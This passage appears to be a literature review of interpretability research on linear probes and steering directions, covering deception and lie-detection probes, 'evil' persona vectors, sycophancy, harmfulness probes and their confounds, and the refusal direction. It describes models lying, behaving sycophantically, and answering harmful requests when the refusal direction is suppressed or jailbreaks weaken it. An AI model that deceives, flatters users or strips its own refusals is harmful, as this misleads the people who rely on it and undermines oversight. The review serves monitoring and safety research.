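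Al Zami and colleagues therefore compared 78 lies with 112 honest replies, all with the same wording, "I do not know the answer." The probe's AUROC fell to 0.779. They also built a direction meant to detect whether the model knows the answer, using 60 questions that it could answer and 60 that nobody could, each followed by the same scripted denial. This direction scored 0.793, above the top of the range for random directions (0.733), and the same method reached 0.840 on Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. The method failed on Gemma-3-27B, although that test had only 34 lies. The lies and honest denials answered different questions, so differences in topic may account for some of the score.

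A very low score can also come from the training examples. If a model answers honestly in all of them, the true answer is always the answer it is about to give, so a truth probe may learn to detect the model's upcoming answer instead of the true one. Such a probe would rank everything backwards on a model that answers falsely. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports this pattern at the final layer, where probes fitted on honest contexts scored near 0 and probes fitted on a mixture of honest and deceptive contexts scored 1.000. The layer therefore still contained information about the true answer, but the first set of probes had picked up something else.

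### Persona vectors

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) developed a more general method in *Persona Vectors*. Their pipeline takes a plain-language description of a character trait and returns a direction for it. For "evil", the description quoted in *Steering at the Source* (2026) begins "actively seeking to harm, manipulate, and cause suffering to humans".

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of the steps. Researchers write several system prompts that ask for the trait and several that ask for its opposite. The model then answers the same 20 questions under both kinds of prompt. One asks what to do with a neighbour's lost wallet full of cash. A second model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and the researchers discard answers that fail on either. *Persona Matters*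 (2026), which reuses the recipe, sets both cut-offs at 50. The researchers then average the activations over the tokens of each remaining answer. The persona vector at each layer is the mean for answers with the trait minus the mean for answers without it.

The filter improves the labels because they now mark misbehaviour that the model carried out, rather than just the instruction to misbehave. But the model still misbehaved because a prompt told it to, so a vector built this way may partly represent playing a role.

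Chen and colleagues found that the projection onto this vector at the end of the prompt, before the model writes anything, predicts how strongly the answer will show the trait. *Neural Transparency* (2025) tested how closely such projections follow instructions, using system prompts that asked for a trait at one of five levels. The requested level explained between 73% and 90% of the variance in the projection for a group of traits that included toxicity. It explained about 56% for sycophancy and 34% for hallucination, the invention of facts. Each result is based on 25 prompts, five per level, and the labels record the requested level, not what the model wrote. The toxicity result therefore shows that the projection tracks requests for toxic language, not that it can detect toxic answers nobody asked for.

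The result for hallucination may be weak because *Steering at the Source* defines it as fabricating details to seem knowledgeable. A model can make up an answer without that aim, since it may simply produce a plausible continuation. Detecting fabricated answers may require measuring whether the model knows the answer. Al Zami and colleagues try to do this with their knowledge direction, but they tested it on false denials, not on fabrications.

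**Shifts during fine-tuning.** Persona vectors can also measure what training does to a model. If *v* is the persona vector scaled to length 1, the shift in a trait is

shift = *v* · (mean activation after fine-tuning − mean activation before)

According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), Chen and colleagues found that persona vectors predict and can control the personality changes that follow fine-tuning on a narrow task. For example, training on insecure code can make a model malicious in unrelated conversations. *Where is the Mind?* proposes that this happens because some fine-tuning has almost the same effect as adding one constant vector to the residual stream. If that vector points along the "evil" direction, fine-tuning is equivalent to steering the model towards evil at every token, whatever the conversation is about. This equivalence holds only to the extent that the added vector is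 constant.

The pipeline works only if the model will produce examples of the trait. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) could not extract an "evil" vector from gpt-oss-20b, because the model refused to answer whenever the system prompt contained that word. A vector from a fine-tuned variant still made the original model behave more maliciously, so the original model could represent the trait even though the pipeline failed to extract a vector for it.

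Much of the evidence for the "evil" vector comes from steering. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted "evil" and "sycophantic" vectors from early versions of the Olmo 3 7B base model, at layer 16 or 20. Adding them to the finished instruct model increased both traits. However, steering does not test whether the projection onto the "evil" vector rises when a model turns malicious without being steered, which monitoring depends on.

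Persona vectors also seem to carry writing style. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compared them with a large set of directions that an algorithm found without labels. A direction for elaborate, dramatic prose was among the ten closest matches for both "evil" and "hallucinating". All the matches were weak, with cosine similarities below 0.4.

### Sycophancy

Bajwa and Poesio trained sycophancy probes on conversations in which a user claims to be a professor and states a belief, such as "Bishkek is in Germany". The researchers supplied the replies, which either agree with a false belief or state the truth. The best probe used the difference in means at layer 19 on the last token of the reply and reached an AUROC of 0.879 on arithmetic questions it had not been trained on.

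A probe could reach much of that score by detecting only agreement. In 29% of the non-sycophantic examples, the user was right and the reply agreed honestly. If the arithmetic test has the same mix, a probe that detected only agreement would rank sycophantic replies above the 71% that disagree and tie with the remaining 29%, for an AUROC of 0.71 + 0.29/2 = 0.855. Bajwa and Poesio acknowledge that they did not test sycophantic agreement against honest agreement, which would show whether the probe detects more than agreement.

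Other studies label what the model itself does. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) counts a case as sycophantic when the model abandons a correct answer for an incorrect one. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) uses probes to predict the ratio of the probability the model gives the correct answer to the probability it gives the user's wrong one, instead of a yes-or-no label. The probes read a reasoning model's activation at the end of each sentence in its output. They explained 74% of the variance in the logarithm of this ratio for R1-Distill-Llama-8B, and 48% for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. This is good evidence that the activations reflect the model's own leaning, although some success is expected because the model computes its answer from these same activations.

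Sycophancy about facts may also differ from sycophancy about opinions. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), probes for each kind detected that kind with an AUROC above 0.90 in both models tested. When the probes were applied to the other kind, AUROC fell by only 0.06 or 0.07 in Gemma-3-12B-IT, but by 0.22 and 0.30 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A single direction may therefore be nearly enough to detect both kinds in the Gemma model, but not in the Llama model.

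### Comparing the labels

The table sets the main AUROCs beside what the test labels mark.

| Behaviour and study | Model and layer | Tokens read | What the test label marks | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, 22 of 80 | Whole answer | Deceptive answers given in a role | 0.964 |
| Deception, Bajwa and Poesio | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 12 of 32 | Whole answer | The situation in the system prompt | 0.992 |
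| Deception, Bajwa and Poesio | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 12 of 32 | Whole answer | Deceptive answers given in a role | 0.706 |
| Deception, Natarajan and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B IT, 20 | Answer without its last five tokens | The model's own answers, ten test sets | 0.374 to 0.984 |
| False denial, Al Zami and colleagues | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, 40 of 80 | Whole answer | The model's own denials, identical wording | 0.793 |
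| Sycophancy, Bajwa and Poesio | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 19 of 32 | Last token of the reply | Supplied replies that agree with a false claim | 0.879 |

The score is highest on the test where the label marks only what the system prompt said. When the model wrote the answers and their wording did not reveal the label, the knowledge direction scored 0.793 on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and 0.840 on Mistral-Small-3.1-24B.

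A model's representations of texts can be linearly separable for reasons unrelated to behaviour. *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations* (Saglam, Kassianik et al., IJCNLP 2025) examined 11 models on texts from six scientific topics. The topics occupied low-dimensional subspaces that flat boundaries could separate, and the separation was clearer in deeper layers. A probe that distinguishes text about weapons from text about cooking may therefore be detecting the topic rather than behaviour.

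Saglam and colleagues also found that prompts designed to elicit reasoning or aligned behaviour made the separation sharper, even when the content stayed the same. The instruction itself therefore affects the activations, and the Apollo training pairs rely on this effect. Saglam and colleagues also built a safety filter from final-layer activations, which substantially increased refusals of malicious requests that the models' own training had failed to stop. The filter was a small neural network, so its success does not show that a linear boundary would have been enough.

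### One direction or several

Some directions work for more than one behaviour. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) trained probes on sycophancy, using the last token of the prompt, and tested them on lying about different facts. The AUROC was 0.844 for Mistral-7B-Instruct and 0.674 for Gemma-2-2B-IT. After further training against sycophancy, the scores fell only slightly, to 0.836 and 0.648. Al Zami and colleagues also found overlap between sycophancy and lying in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. When they excluded the denials of knowledge, a direction derived from sycophantic and anti-sycophantic roles detected lies slightly better than one derived from deceptive and honest roles, with average scores of 0.936 and 0.917.

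One possible reason is that both directions partly measure how far the model has moved from its usual character. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three models play 275 roles and computed a vector for each. Between 4 and 19 principal components explained 70% of the variance among these vectors. The first component ran from roles close to the default assistant, such as consultant and evaluator, to fantastical ones such as ghost and bard. When they repeated the analysis with 240 traits, the first component ran from calm and methodical to flippant and bitter. Vectors for several unwanted traits could share this component without the traits having anything more specific in common.

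If so, probes restricted to the main persona components might carry over better from one kind of lie to another. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) found that they did in models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. But when Al Zami and colleagues tried this on the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, a probe on the top three components averaged 0.639 on other test sets, while an ordinary probe on the full activations averaged 0.732.

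Capturing deception probably takes more than one direction. Natarajan and colleagues trained probes for 16 types of deception and compared their scores on the same answers. The probes for evasion, exaggeration, forgery and three other types agreed closely, with correlations between 0.84 and 0.97. Those for bluffing, concealment and outright lies formed a second group that agreed much less closely, and the probe for counterfeiting matched none of the others. This suggests a few directions rather than one for each type.

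Results also vary between models. Al Zami and colleagues built their main persona direction from 12 roles that deceive or feign ignorance and 13 honest ones. It averaged about 0.90 on the lies of both Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and Gemma-3-27B, but only 0.441, slightly worse than guessing, on those of Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. Qwen had often failed to stay in role while producing the training answers, so they rewrote the prompts until it stayed in role in 69% of cases, the same share as Llama. Even then, the direction carried over less well than an ordinary probe.

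## Control experiments on what a probe reads

Harmful requests usually differ from harmless ones in wording, form and length as well as harmfulness, and they often come from different data sets. If the training and test examples share these differences, a probe that relies on them will pass an ordinary held-out test. Control experiments either measure how well one of these differences predicts the label by itself or remove it and test whether the probe still works.

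### How far the text alone gets

The easiest control to run is a classifier that uses only the text, not the model's activations. Most studies use TF-IDF, which represents a text by its word counts and gives less weight to common words. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), this baseline reached an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.98 on toxic text and on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. A probe that scores 0.95 on such data may therefore be no more informative than a list of suspicious words. On positive and negative reviews, word counts reached only 0.83 while a probe reached 0.97, because the meaning of phrases like "not bad" depends on how the words combine.

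Some of the sycophancy results look weaker when the activation probes are compared with a word-count classifier. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, such a classifier scored between 0.84 and 0.97 on the same replies, only 0.01 to 0.08 below the probes.

How much probes outperform text classifiers depends on the test set. In XSTest, the set of contrasting prompts that Tsatsos used, harmful and harmless prompts share alarming words. The best text classifier scored 0.728 on it, while probes on four base models scored 0.878 to 0.931. On a second set, OR-Bench, the text classifier scored 0.640 and the probes scored 0.669 to 0.840. The probes also flagged 29% to 42% of the OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful but are not. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) reports a clearer success. Its probe for high-stakes conversations easily beat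 a word-count classifier on outside data, but it also learned which tokens to attend to, so it was not a plain linear probe.

Two classifiers can reach the same score using different information, so equal scores don't prove that the probe relies on words. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) gives more direct evidence by tracing probe scores back to features inside the model. Two features in the first layer, before the model has done much processing, accounted for most of a toxicity probe's signal. One of the most informative features for a truth probe responded to place names, which were common in that data set's false statements, such as "The Capital of France is Berlin".

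**Dataset source.** In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained probes for malicious prompts on 18 data sets. Six contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so a probe could label prompts from those eleven correctly just by recognising their source. A separate classifier could identify the source data set with up to 96.6% accuracy. With ordinary cross-validation, the probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.996. When Fomin held out each data set in turn for testing, the pooled AUROC fell to 0.912. Recognisable sources may not explain all of this drop, because the data sets also contain different kinds of attack. Methods designed to remove the source information did not close the gap. Cao and colleagues also ran a test on unseen sources.

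**Position and length.** *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) studied prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in an email or web page for an AI agent to read. The usual test of a probe compares the moment after the agent reads an injection with other moments in the same conversations. Seven numbers describing position in the conversation and text length were enough to reach an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98 on this test.

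### Random labels

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the probe's own capacity to learn. They worked with ELMo, an early language model, and the task of labelling each word with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and kept it fixed wherever the word appeared. A probe can do well on this task only by memorising words. They defined

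selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on random labels, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The two probes did about equally well on the real task, but the network could have reached its score largely by memorising words.

Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that each word's identity is easier to read from the first layer.

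*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the control task hardly resembles the real one, because a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in real language but keeps one label in the control task, which makes pure memorisation the best strategy. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on the control task fell substantially when the activations came from a model with random weights, so the control score depends on the activations as well as the probe.

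Studies of harmful requests usually only shuffle the labels of whole prompts. This control can expose a leak between the training and test sets, but it cannot show whether a probe detects harmfulness or only violent words. Shuffling breaks the link between the label and every cue, including vocabulary and length, so either probe would fall to 0.5.

One remedy is to shuffle labels only among examples that share the suspected cue. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for probes that predict success from a hidden state in a model's written reasoning, where later positions might succeed more often. Shuffling the labels within each position preserves that position's success rate, so the control probe can still use position but nothing else. The real probes beat the control by an average of 0.284 AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen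 2.5 7B. The same method could control for data source if each source contained both classes, but when all the harmful prompts come from AdvBench and all the harmless ones from Alpaca, shuffling within a source leaves every label the same.

### Harmless prompts in harmful form

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known tests of whether probes detect harmfulness. They trained linear classifiers on the last token's activation in the last layer of seven instruct models. The probes' accuracy exceeded 98% when the test prompts came from the same data sets as the training prompts. A simple classifier that counted words and short phrases scored between 84% and 100%, mostly above 95%.

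They then trained probes on Alpaca and one harmful collection, and tested them on other datasets. The probes detected between 0% and 30.5% of HarmBench requests and between 0.4% and 43.4% of AdvBench requests. These are detection rates at a fixed threshold, so a shift in all the scores could explain some of the failure, but not all of it. One probe on Gemma-3-27B flagged 16.5% of the harmful HarmBench requests but 20.8% of the harmless Dolly instructions, so at that threshold it did worse than random flagging.

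To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each request while keeping its grammar and length. "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes correctly classified only 8% to 37% of these cleaned prompts as harmless. When GPT-4o paraphrased the cleaned prompts to change their form, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of harmful XSTest prompts that contain alarming words. Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes had learned instructional phrasing and trigger words instead of harmfulness.

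Probes trained on Alpaca and BeaverTailsEval and tested on AdvBench were about as accurate on three base models (33% to 47%) as on their instruct versions (34% to 43%). Instruction tuning raised accuracy slightly for Gemma but not for Llama or Qwen.

These experiments are strong evidence against the probes but weaker evidence about the models. The training data contained hardly any harmless prompts written in the same form as harmful ones, so the probe was not trained to ignore form. When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models whether prompts were harmful, at least 96.5% of their answers were correct on two harmful and two harmless data sets. These models could therefore tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, at least when asked.

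David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, tried to use that ability by adding a short instruction to classify the input after the user's message and reading the activation there. Average AUROC on data sets left out of training rose by up to about four points. Asking for a choice between the meaningless labels "A" and "B" worked about as well as asking for "malicious" or "benign", so they do not claim that the probe reads harmfulness.

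Researchers can also improve the training examples. Kale and Vishwanath paired each prompt injection with a "clean twin", the same moment in the same task without the injection, and with a harmless notice in the attack's formatting. Across six models, a probe trained on the usual data flagged a median of 59% of the twins and 95% of the notices. Adding such examples to the training data lowered these rates to 17% and 11%, and raised the AUROC for distinguishing attacks from their twins from 0.92 to 0.98. In applications missing from the training data, false alarms also fell, but AUROC rose only from 0.91 to 0.92. Matched examples can remove the cues that researchers know about, but the probe may still depend on details of the training applications.

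Deception probes need matched examples too. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) ran two of the Apollo probes on text that sounds deceptive but has no deceptive purpose, such as sarcasm, an actor rehearsing a line, or a translation of someone else's lie. The probes often flagged this text as deceptive. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, probes trained on honest and deceptive instructions could still tell the instructions apart when the model's reply made no true-or-false claims and so contained no lie.

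*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) separates truth from three things that often accompany it: how likely the model finds an answer, what its assigned character would believe, and whether the answer follows the instructions. In each test set, one of these favours the false answer, so a probe that tracks likelihood or obedience instead of truth would rank the false answer above the true one.

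### A harmfulness direction before training

A model with random weights is another control, because it has learned nothing about harm. An exploratory forum report from August 2026 includes this case in a study of one model, Olmo 3 7B. The researchers used 39 checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved during training. Of these, 28 came from the main stage of pre-training, starting at step 0, when the weights were still random. The last four were the finished base model and the versions after supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning.

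The harmful prompts came from BeaverTails and covered seven categories: discrimination, drug abuse, financial crime, hate speech, non-violent crime, privacy violation and violence. Each category had 1,000 training prompts and up to 150 test prompts, with equal numbers of harmless prompts from Alpaca. For each category and checkpoint, the researchers computed the difference in means at layer 15, which had given the best AUROC for general harm in the final instruct model.

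The probe's AUROC was already about 0.9 near initialisation. Even random weights turn different words into different activations, so a direction can separate two sets of prompts by vocabulary alone. The researchers then had a language model rewrite the test prompts with different words but the same meaning. At early checkpoints, this lowered AUROC to roughly 0.6 to 0.8 in some categories. AUROC for violence and privacy stayed near 1 even at initialisation, so the rewriting must have left other cues in place. Length may be one, because the instructions for rewriting harmful prompts asked for the same average length and punctuation as the training set, but the instructions for harmless prompts did not.

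After supervised fine-tuning, scores on the reworded prompts were high again. This suggests that the trained model represents harmful requests in a way that does not depend on particular words, although any remaining cues would also raise the score.

The researchers also used the cleaned and paraphrased prompts from Wang and colleagues. When harmful requests were compared with cleaned ones, which share their form, AUROC was near chance at initialisation and rose more or less steadily during training. When harmful requests were compared with paraphrased ones, high scores reappeared early in training. Paraphrasing had made the harmless prompts differ in form from the harmful ones again, and a direction from an almost untrained model could separate the two sets by this difference. Together, the two comparisons suggest that form, and not just vocabulary, explained some of the early scores.

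For comparison, the researchers tried a direction for the truth of statements about cities. Its AUROC rose during pre-training instead of starting near the ceiling. The early success with harmful prompts therefore probably comes from how those data sets differ, not from the method.

**Random labels at different checkpoints.** The researchers also recomputed the general harm direction 20 times with random training labels and tested it against the true ones. The mean AUROC was 0.512, close to chance, but single runs at later checkpoints could score very high or very low. If, by chance, 51% of the prompts in one random group are harmful and 49% in the other, the difference in means contains 2% of the real difference between harmful and harmless prompts, plus noise. When the real classes are far apart, even that 2% can rank most prompts correctly, or backwards if the imbalance goes the other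 way.

**Directions across training.** Directions from neighbouring checkpoints were similar and fell into three blocks: early and middle pre-training, late pre-training, and post-training. Directions from the three post-trained versions clustered tightly, and the largest change was between the base model and supervised fine-tuning. The pattern was nearly the same in every category, so it may reflect a change in the whole activation space rather than one specific to harmfulness. The cosine similarities also compare plain differences in means, which a few very large entries can dominate.

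Despite the large rotation, directions from about step 80,000 onwards still separated the original test prompts in later checkpoints, including the post-trained ones. Directions from steps 1,000 and 10,000 worked during pre-training but got worse after post-training. These tests used prompts with the original vocabulary, so they show that a separation carries over, but not that it is based on harm.

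The seven categories always had distinct directions. Those for violence, non-violent crime, financial crime and drug abuse were close to each other, while the privacy direction stayed apart throughout. Supervised fine-tuning moved the privacy and hate speech directions somewhat closer to the general harm direction, but some distance remained. Some of this arrangement was already present at step 0, so it partly reflects which categories share words.

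**Steering with directions from different checkpoints.** The researchers added directions from six checkpoints to the activations of the instruct model, which refused about 31% of a mixed set of harmful and harmless questions. The earliest directions made the output incoherent, and even after rescaling had no reliable effect on refusals. Directions from around step 100,000 onward changed the refusal rate predictably but modestly. Post-training directions had much larger effects, and even small additions could raise refusals sharply. Pushing towards harmlessness reduced refusals only a little.

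The earliest directions separated the original test prompts with an AUROC of about 0.9 but could not be used to steer the model. Later directions did affect refusals, but refusal is only an indirect measure of whether the model represents a request as harmful.

### When the two classes come from two models

Some studies create an undesired behaviour by fine-tuning and then compare the altered model with a normal one. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) did this with five models of 1.4 to 9 billion parameters. Zolfaghari trained one version of each model on correct answers to TruthfulQA questions and another on plausible but incorrect answers. Zolfaghari calls the result "synthetic dishonesty", because nothing shows that the second version knows the right answer and hides it. Both versions were trained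 with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which adds a small set of trainable weights and leaves the original ones fixed.

Linear probes separated the activations of the two versions almost perfectly. The best AUROC was 1.000 in four models, reached within the first three layers, and 0.9997 in the smallest model. Zolfaghari ruled out several simple explanations. AUROC was near chance with shuffled labels (0.495 to 0.500) and with response length alone (0.487 to 0.522), and keeping related examples on the same side of the train-test split made little difference.

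But these controls did not address the most obvious difference between the two classes, that they came from different models. Zolfaghari therefore fine-tuned two more versions of each model on random data unrelated to honesty. A probe could tell these two versions apart with an AUROC of about 0.99 to 1.00 from the first layer onwards.

Suppose fine-tuning shifts all of one model's activations by 0.1 along a direction in which their standard deviation is normally only 0.01. The two models are then ten standard deviations apart in that direction, whatever the input. A probe could separate them by detecting this shift alone, and it would flag the "dishonest" model even when that model gave a true answer. It would also work on questions from a new subject, because the shift would still be there. Zolfaghari's probes carried over from TruthfulQA to MMLU, a set of school and university questions,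 with AUROCs of at least 0.993 in four models, but in this design that result is no evidence that they detect dishonesty.

The average cosine below 0.05 between the fine-tuning fingerprint and the honesty direction is weak evidence for Zolfaghari's claim that the two are largely separate. Two unrelated pairs of fine-tuned models may each have their own arbitrary fingerprint, and two arbitrary directions in thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular. We would therefore expect a low cosine even if the "honesty" direction were only the fingerprint of its own pair. The study makes a sounder recommendation, which is that any probe study that builds its two classes by fine-tuning two models should require the fingerprint control.

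Probes on the unmodified models reached 0.725 to 0.838. This signal must come from differences between the correct and incorrect answers, since each probe used only one model. A cleaner test of the fine-tuned versions would give both models the same true and false answers, or train many models of each kind and test the probe on models not used to train it.

Rewording the questions lowered the original probes' AUROC to between 0.52 and 0.59. Zolfaghari concludes that the direction depends on the wording of the training questions. However, a constant fingerprint should survive rewording, so the drop may have another cause. The original computing environment had been lost, and this experiment may have used different LoRA settings from the main one.

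Steering showed no clear causal effect either. Zolfaghari added the direction to the honest models and counted incorrect answers to 60 questions per setting. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering towards dishonesty raised the error rate from 53% to 80%, and steering equally strongly in the opposite direction raised it to 78%. Many of the sampled outputs had turned into repeated words, so the error rate probably rose because steering damaged the model. In the other models, the differences were small compared with the sampling error, and Zolfaghari draws no causal conclusion.

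### Controls for a claim of linear representation

*Excess Separability* (2026), a study of whether models have seen test questions in training, combines random labels with the strongest classifier that surface differences allow. A claim that a model linearly represents harmfulness or dishonesty should pass these two controls and several others:

- The probe clearly beats a classifier that uses only words, length and position, with the same training and test examples.
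- Its score lies well outside the range from many runs with shuffled labels. Where sources contain both classes, the shuffling stays within each source.
- The same method does much worse on a randomly initialised copy of the model.
- The probe works on harmful and harmless examples from sources that were not in its training data.
- It passes harmless examples with the words and form of harmful ones, and still catches harmful examples after rewording.
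- If the classes come from different models, the probe also works on models left out of its training, and a control pair tuned on unrelated data shows how large the fingerprint is.
- If the claim is that the model uses the direction, changing the activations along it has the predicted effect on behaviour, larger than that of random directions of the same length, while the output stays coherent.

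## Intervention experiments on harmfulness and refusal

A probe can detect a difference in a model's activations, but it cannot show whether later layers respond to that difference. Researchers test this with intervention experiments, in which they change the activation while the model runs and observe the output, so any effect has to pass through the later layers.

An activation with two entries shows how the two tests can disagree. Suppose both entries are near 10 for harmful requests and near 0 for harmless ones, but the layers that produce refusals use only the second entry. A probe on the first entry would separate the requests perfectly, yet raising that entry on a harmless request would change nothing. Raising the second entry would make the model refuse. More generally, let *R*(*x*) be the model's tendency to refuse, as a function of the activation *x*. For a small push of size *α*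 along a direction *r* of length 1,

change in *R* ≈ *α* × (*g* · *r*)

where *g* is the gradient, which points the way *R* rises fastest. The probe's weights do not appear in this formula.

Adding a direction to the model's activations tests whether it can produce a behaviour. Suppressing the direction tests whether a behaviour the model already shows depends on it, which is better evidence that the model uses the direction without intervention. Both tests need random directions of the same length as controls.

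### The single refusal direction

Arditi and colleagues ran both tests on 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed a direction from the difference between the mean activations on harmful and harmless instructions at the template tokens. Strengthening the activations along this direction made the models refuse harmless instructions, and suppressing them made the models answer many harmful ones. They base their claim that a single direction mediates refusal on these two results.

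Later work found similar directions in other settings. *Refusal Direction Is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang et al., 2025) reports that a refusal direction from one language also works in others. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (Bosco and Srinivasan, 2026) studies models that pass information between tokens through a running memory instead of attention. In one of these, Falcon-Mamba-7B, adding the refusal direction whenever a probe flagged a prompt as harmful lowered the success rate of one common kind of jailbreak from 98% to 5%.

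These experiments show that the direction affects refusal, but refusal rates alone cannot show whether it represents refusal or harmfulness. A direction that represents harmfulness should also make a model refuse more, because chat models have learned to refuse requests that look harmful.

### Harmfulness and refusal at two token positions

Zhao and colleagues computed the centre of the activations for each of two groups of requests that models handle as intended: harmful requests they refuse and harmless requests they accept. They then checked which centre the mishandled requests were closer to.

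At the request's last token, activations tended to group by whether the request was harmful, even when the model accepted a harmful request or refused a harmless one. At the template's last token, they tended to group by whether the model refused. The activations therefore seem to reflect the content of the request first and the coming response a few tokens later.

Zhao and colleagues define the harmfulness direction as the difference between the harmful and harmless centres at the request's last token. In Llama 2, its cosine similarity with the refusal direction is only about 0.1. Adding either direction to harmless requests made Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 refuse them, so the researchers needed a test in which the two directions would produce different answers.

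In their reply-inversion test, Zhao and colleagues put the question "Could this user prompt cause harm?" after the request and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". A harmful request should then get "Certainly", which sounds agreeable, and a harmless one should get "No", which resembles a refusal. Their slides include the following example answers.

| Request | No steering | Steering along the harmfulness direction | Adding the refusal direction |
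|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | No (direction reversed) | No |

The evidence for the harmfulness direction is good. Steering along it changed the answer both ways. In the cake example, the answer changed from "No" to "Certainly", the opposite of a refusal word. If the direction had only made refusal words more likely, the answer would have stayed "No".

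The result for the refusal direction is less clear. Zhao and colleagues take the unchanged "No" for the cake request to mean that the model still classed it as harmless. But the same direction changed the answer for the bomb request from "Certainly" to "No", which, taken literally, means the model no longer classed bomb-making as harmful. They interpret this "No" as a refusal word that the direction produces directly. But if the direction produces "No" for any request, the "No" for the cake is also weak evidence of how the model classed that request. Replacing the two words with neutral labels, such as "A" and "B", would give a clearer test.

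### What counts as a refusal

A reader with the username jamies raised a related objection in the online discussion. In the ordinary steering experiment, the refusal rate was the share of replies containing stock phrases such as "Sorry", but in the reply-inversion test it was the share of "No" answers. Answering "No" is not a true refusal, because it answers the question instead of declining to. jamies argued that if the refusal direction mostly produced "No", this might undermine the claim that it mediates refusal at all.

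Zhao, the paper's first author, confirmed that the two rates measured different things. Zhao said the name "refusal direction" describes the effect of steering, which may be shallower than a true refusal because the direction may simply make refusal words more likely. Jamies then asked what would happen without the instruction to answer "Certainly" or "No". Zhao expected some replies to decline to answer and others to say something like "No", but was unsure whether models represent the idea of declining or only the words.

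Results from Bosco and Srinivasan suggest that the distinction matters in practice. They added the refusal direction to Falcon-Mamba while prompting it to play a character who would comply with harmful requests. The number of replies that opened with a disclaimer rose from 13 to 169 out of 200. But some of these replies went on to comply, and a judge model still rated 30% of all replies as harmful, down from 81.5% without steering. Steering therefore reduced harmful replies as well as changing the opening words, but counting refusal phrases would have overstated its effect. On Mistral-7B, the same kind of steering raised the rate of harmful replies from 63.5% to 78%.

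*Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) provides separate evidence that harmfulness and refusal have different internal signals. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rebuilds each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned dictionary. The study selected features using several categories of harmful request, then sorted them by how much changing them affected refusals, not by written descriptions of the features. The refusal features had a stronger effect than the harm features, which seem to come earlier in the computation. That order would explain why steering with either kind can produce a refusal.

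Zhao and colleagues found that jailbreak prompts generally weakened the refusal signal, while the harmfulness signal stayed strong for some of them, and they built a detector based on the harmfulness signal. *HARC* (2026) also treats the two directions as separable, but describes jailbreaks as suppressing both before the answer begins. How much of the harmfulness signal remains probably depends on the attack. *HARC* proposes fine-tuning that ties the two directions together.

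### Concept cones

If one direction controls refusal, directions at right angles to it should have little effect. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) tested this in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*. They searched for directions, rather than computing them from class means, and required each to meet two conditions. Adding more of the direction had to make refusal steadily more likely, and suppressing it had to change responses to harmful requests without changing responses to harmless ones.

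They found whole regions of such directions, which they call concept cones. A cone consists of all the combinations

*r* = *λ*₁*b*₁ + *λ*₂*b*₂ + … + *λ*ₙ*b*ₙ

in which the directions *b* are at right angles to each other and no weight *λ* is negative. Every model tested had cones of up to five dimensions, although the weakest directions in a cone had less effect as the number of dimensions grew. In the Qwen family, this decline was slower in larger models, perhaps because their activations have more entries (5,120 in the 14-billion-parameter model and 1,536 in the one with 1.5 billion).

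Perpendicular directions can still affect each other because the later layers are not linear. Wollschläger and colleagues found a direction perpendicular to the usual refusal direction, but suppressing either one weakened the other in later layers. They therefore proposed a stricter condition, representational independence, which requires that suppressing either direction leave the other's cosine similarity with the activations unchanged at every layer.

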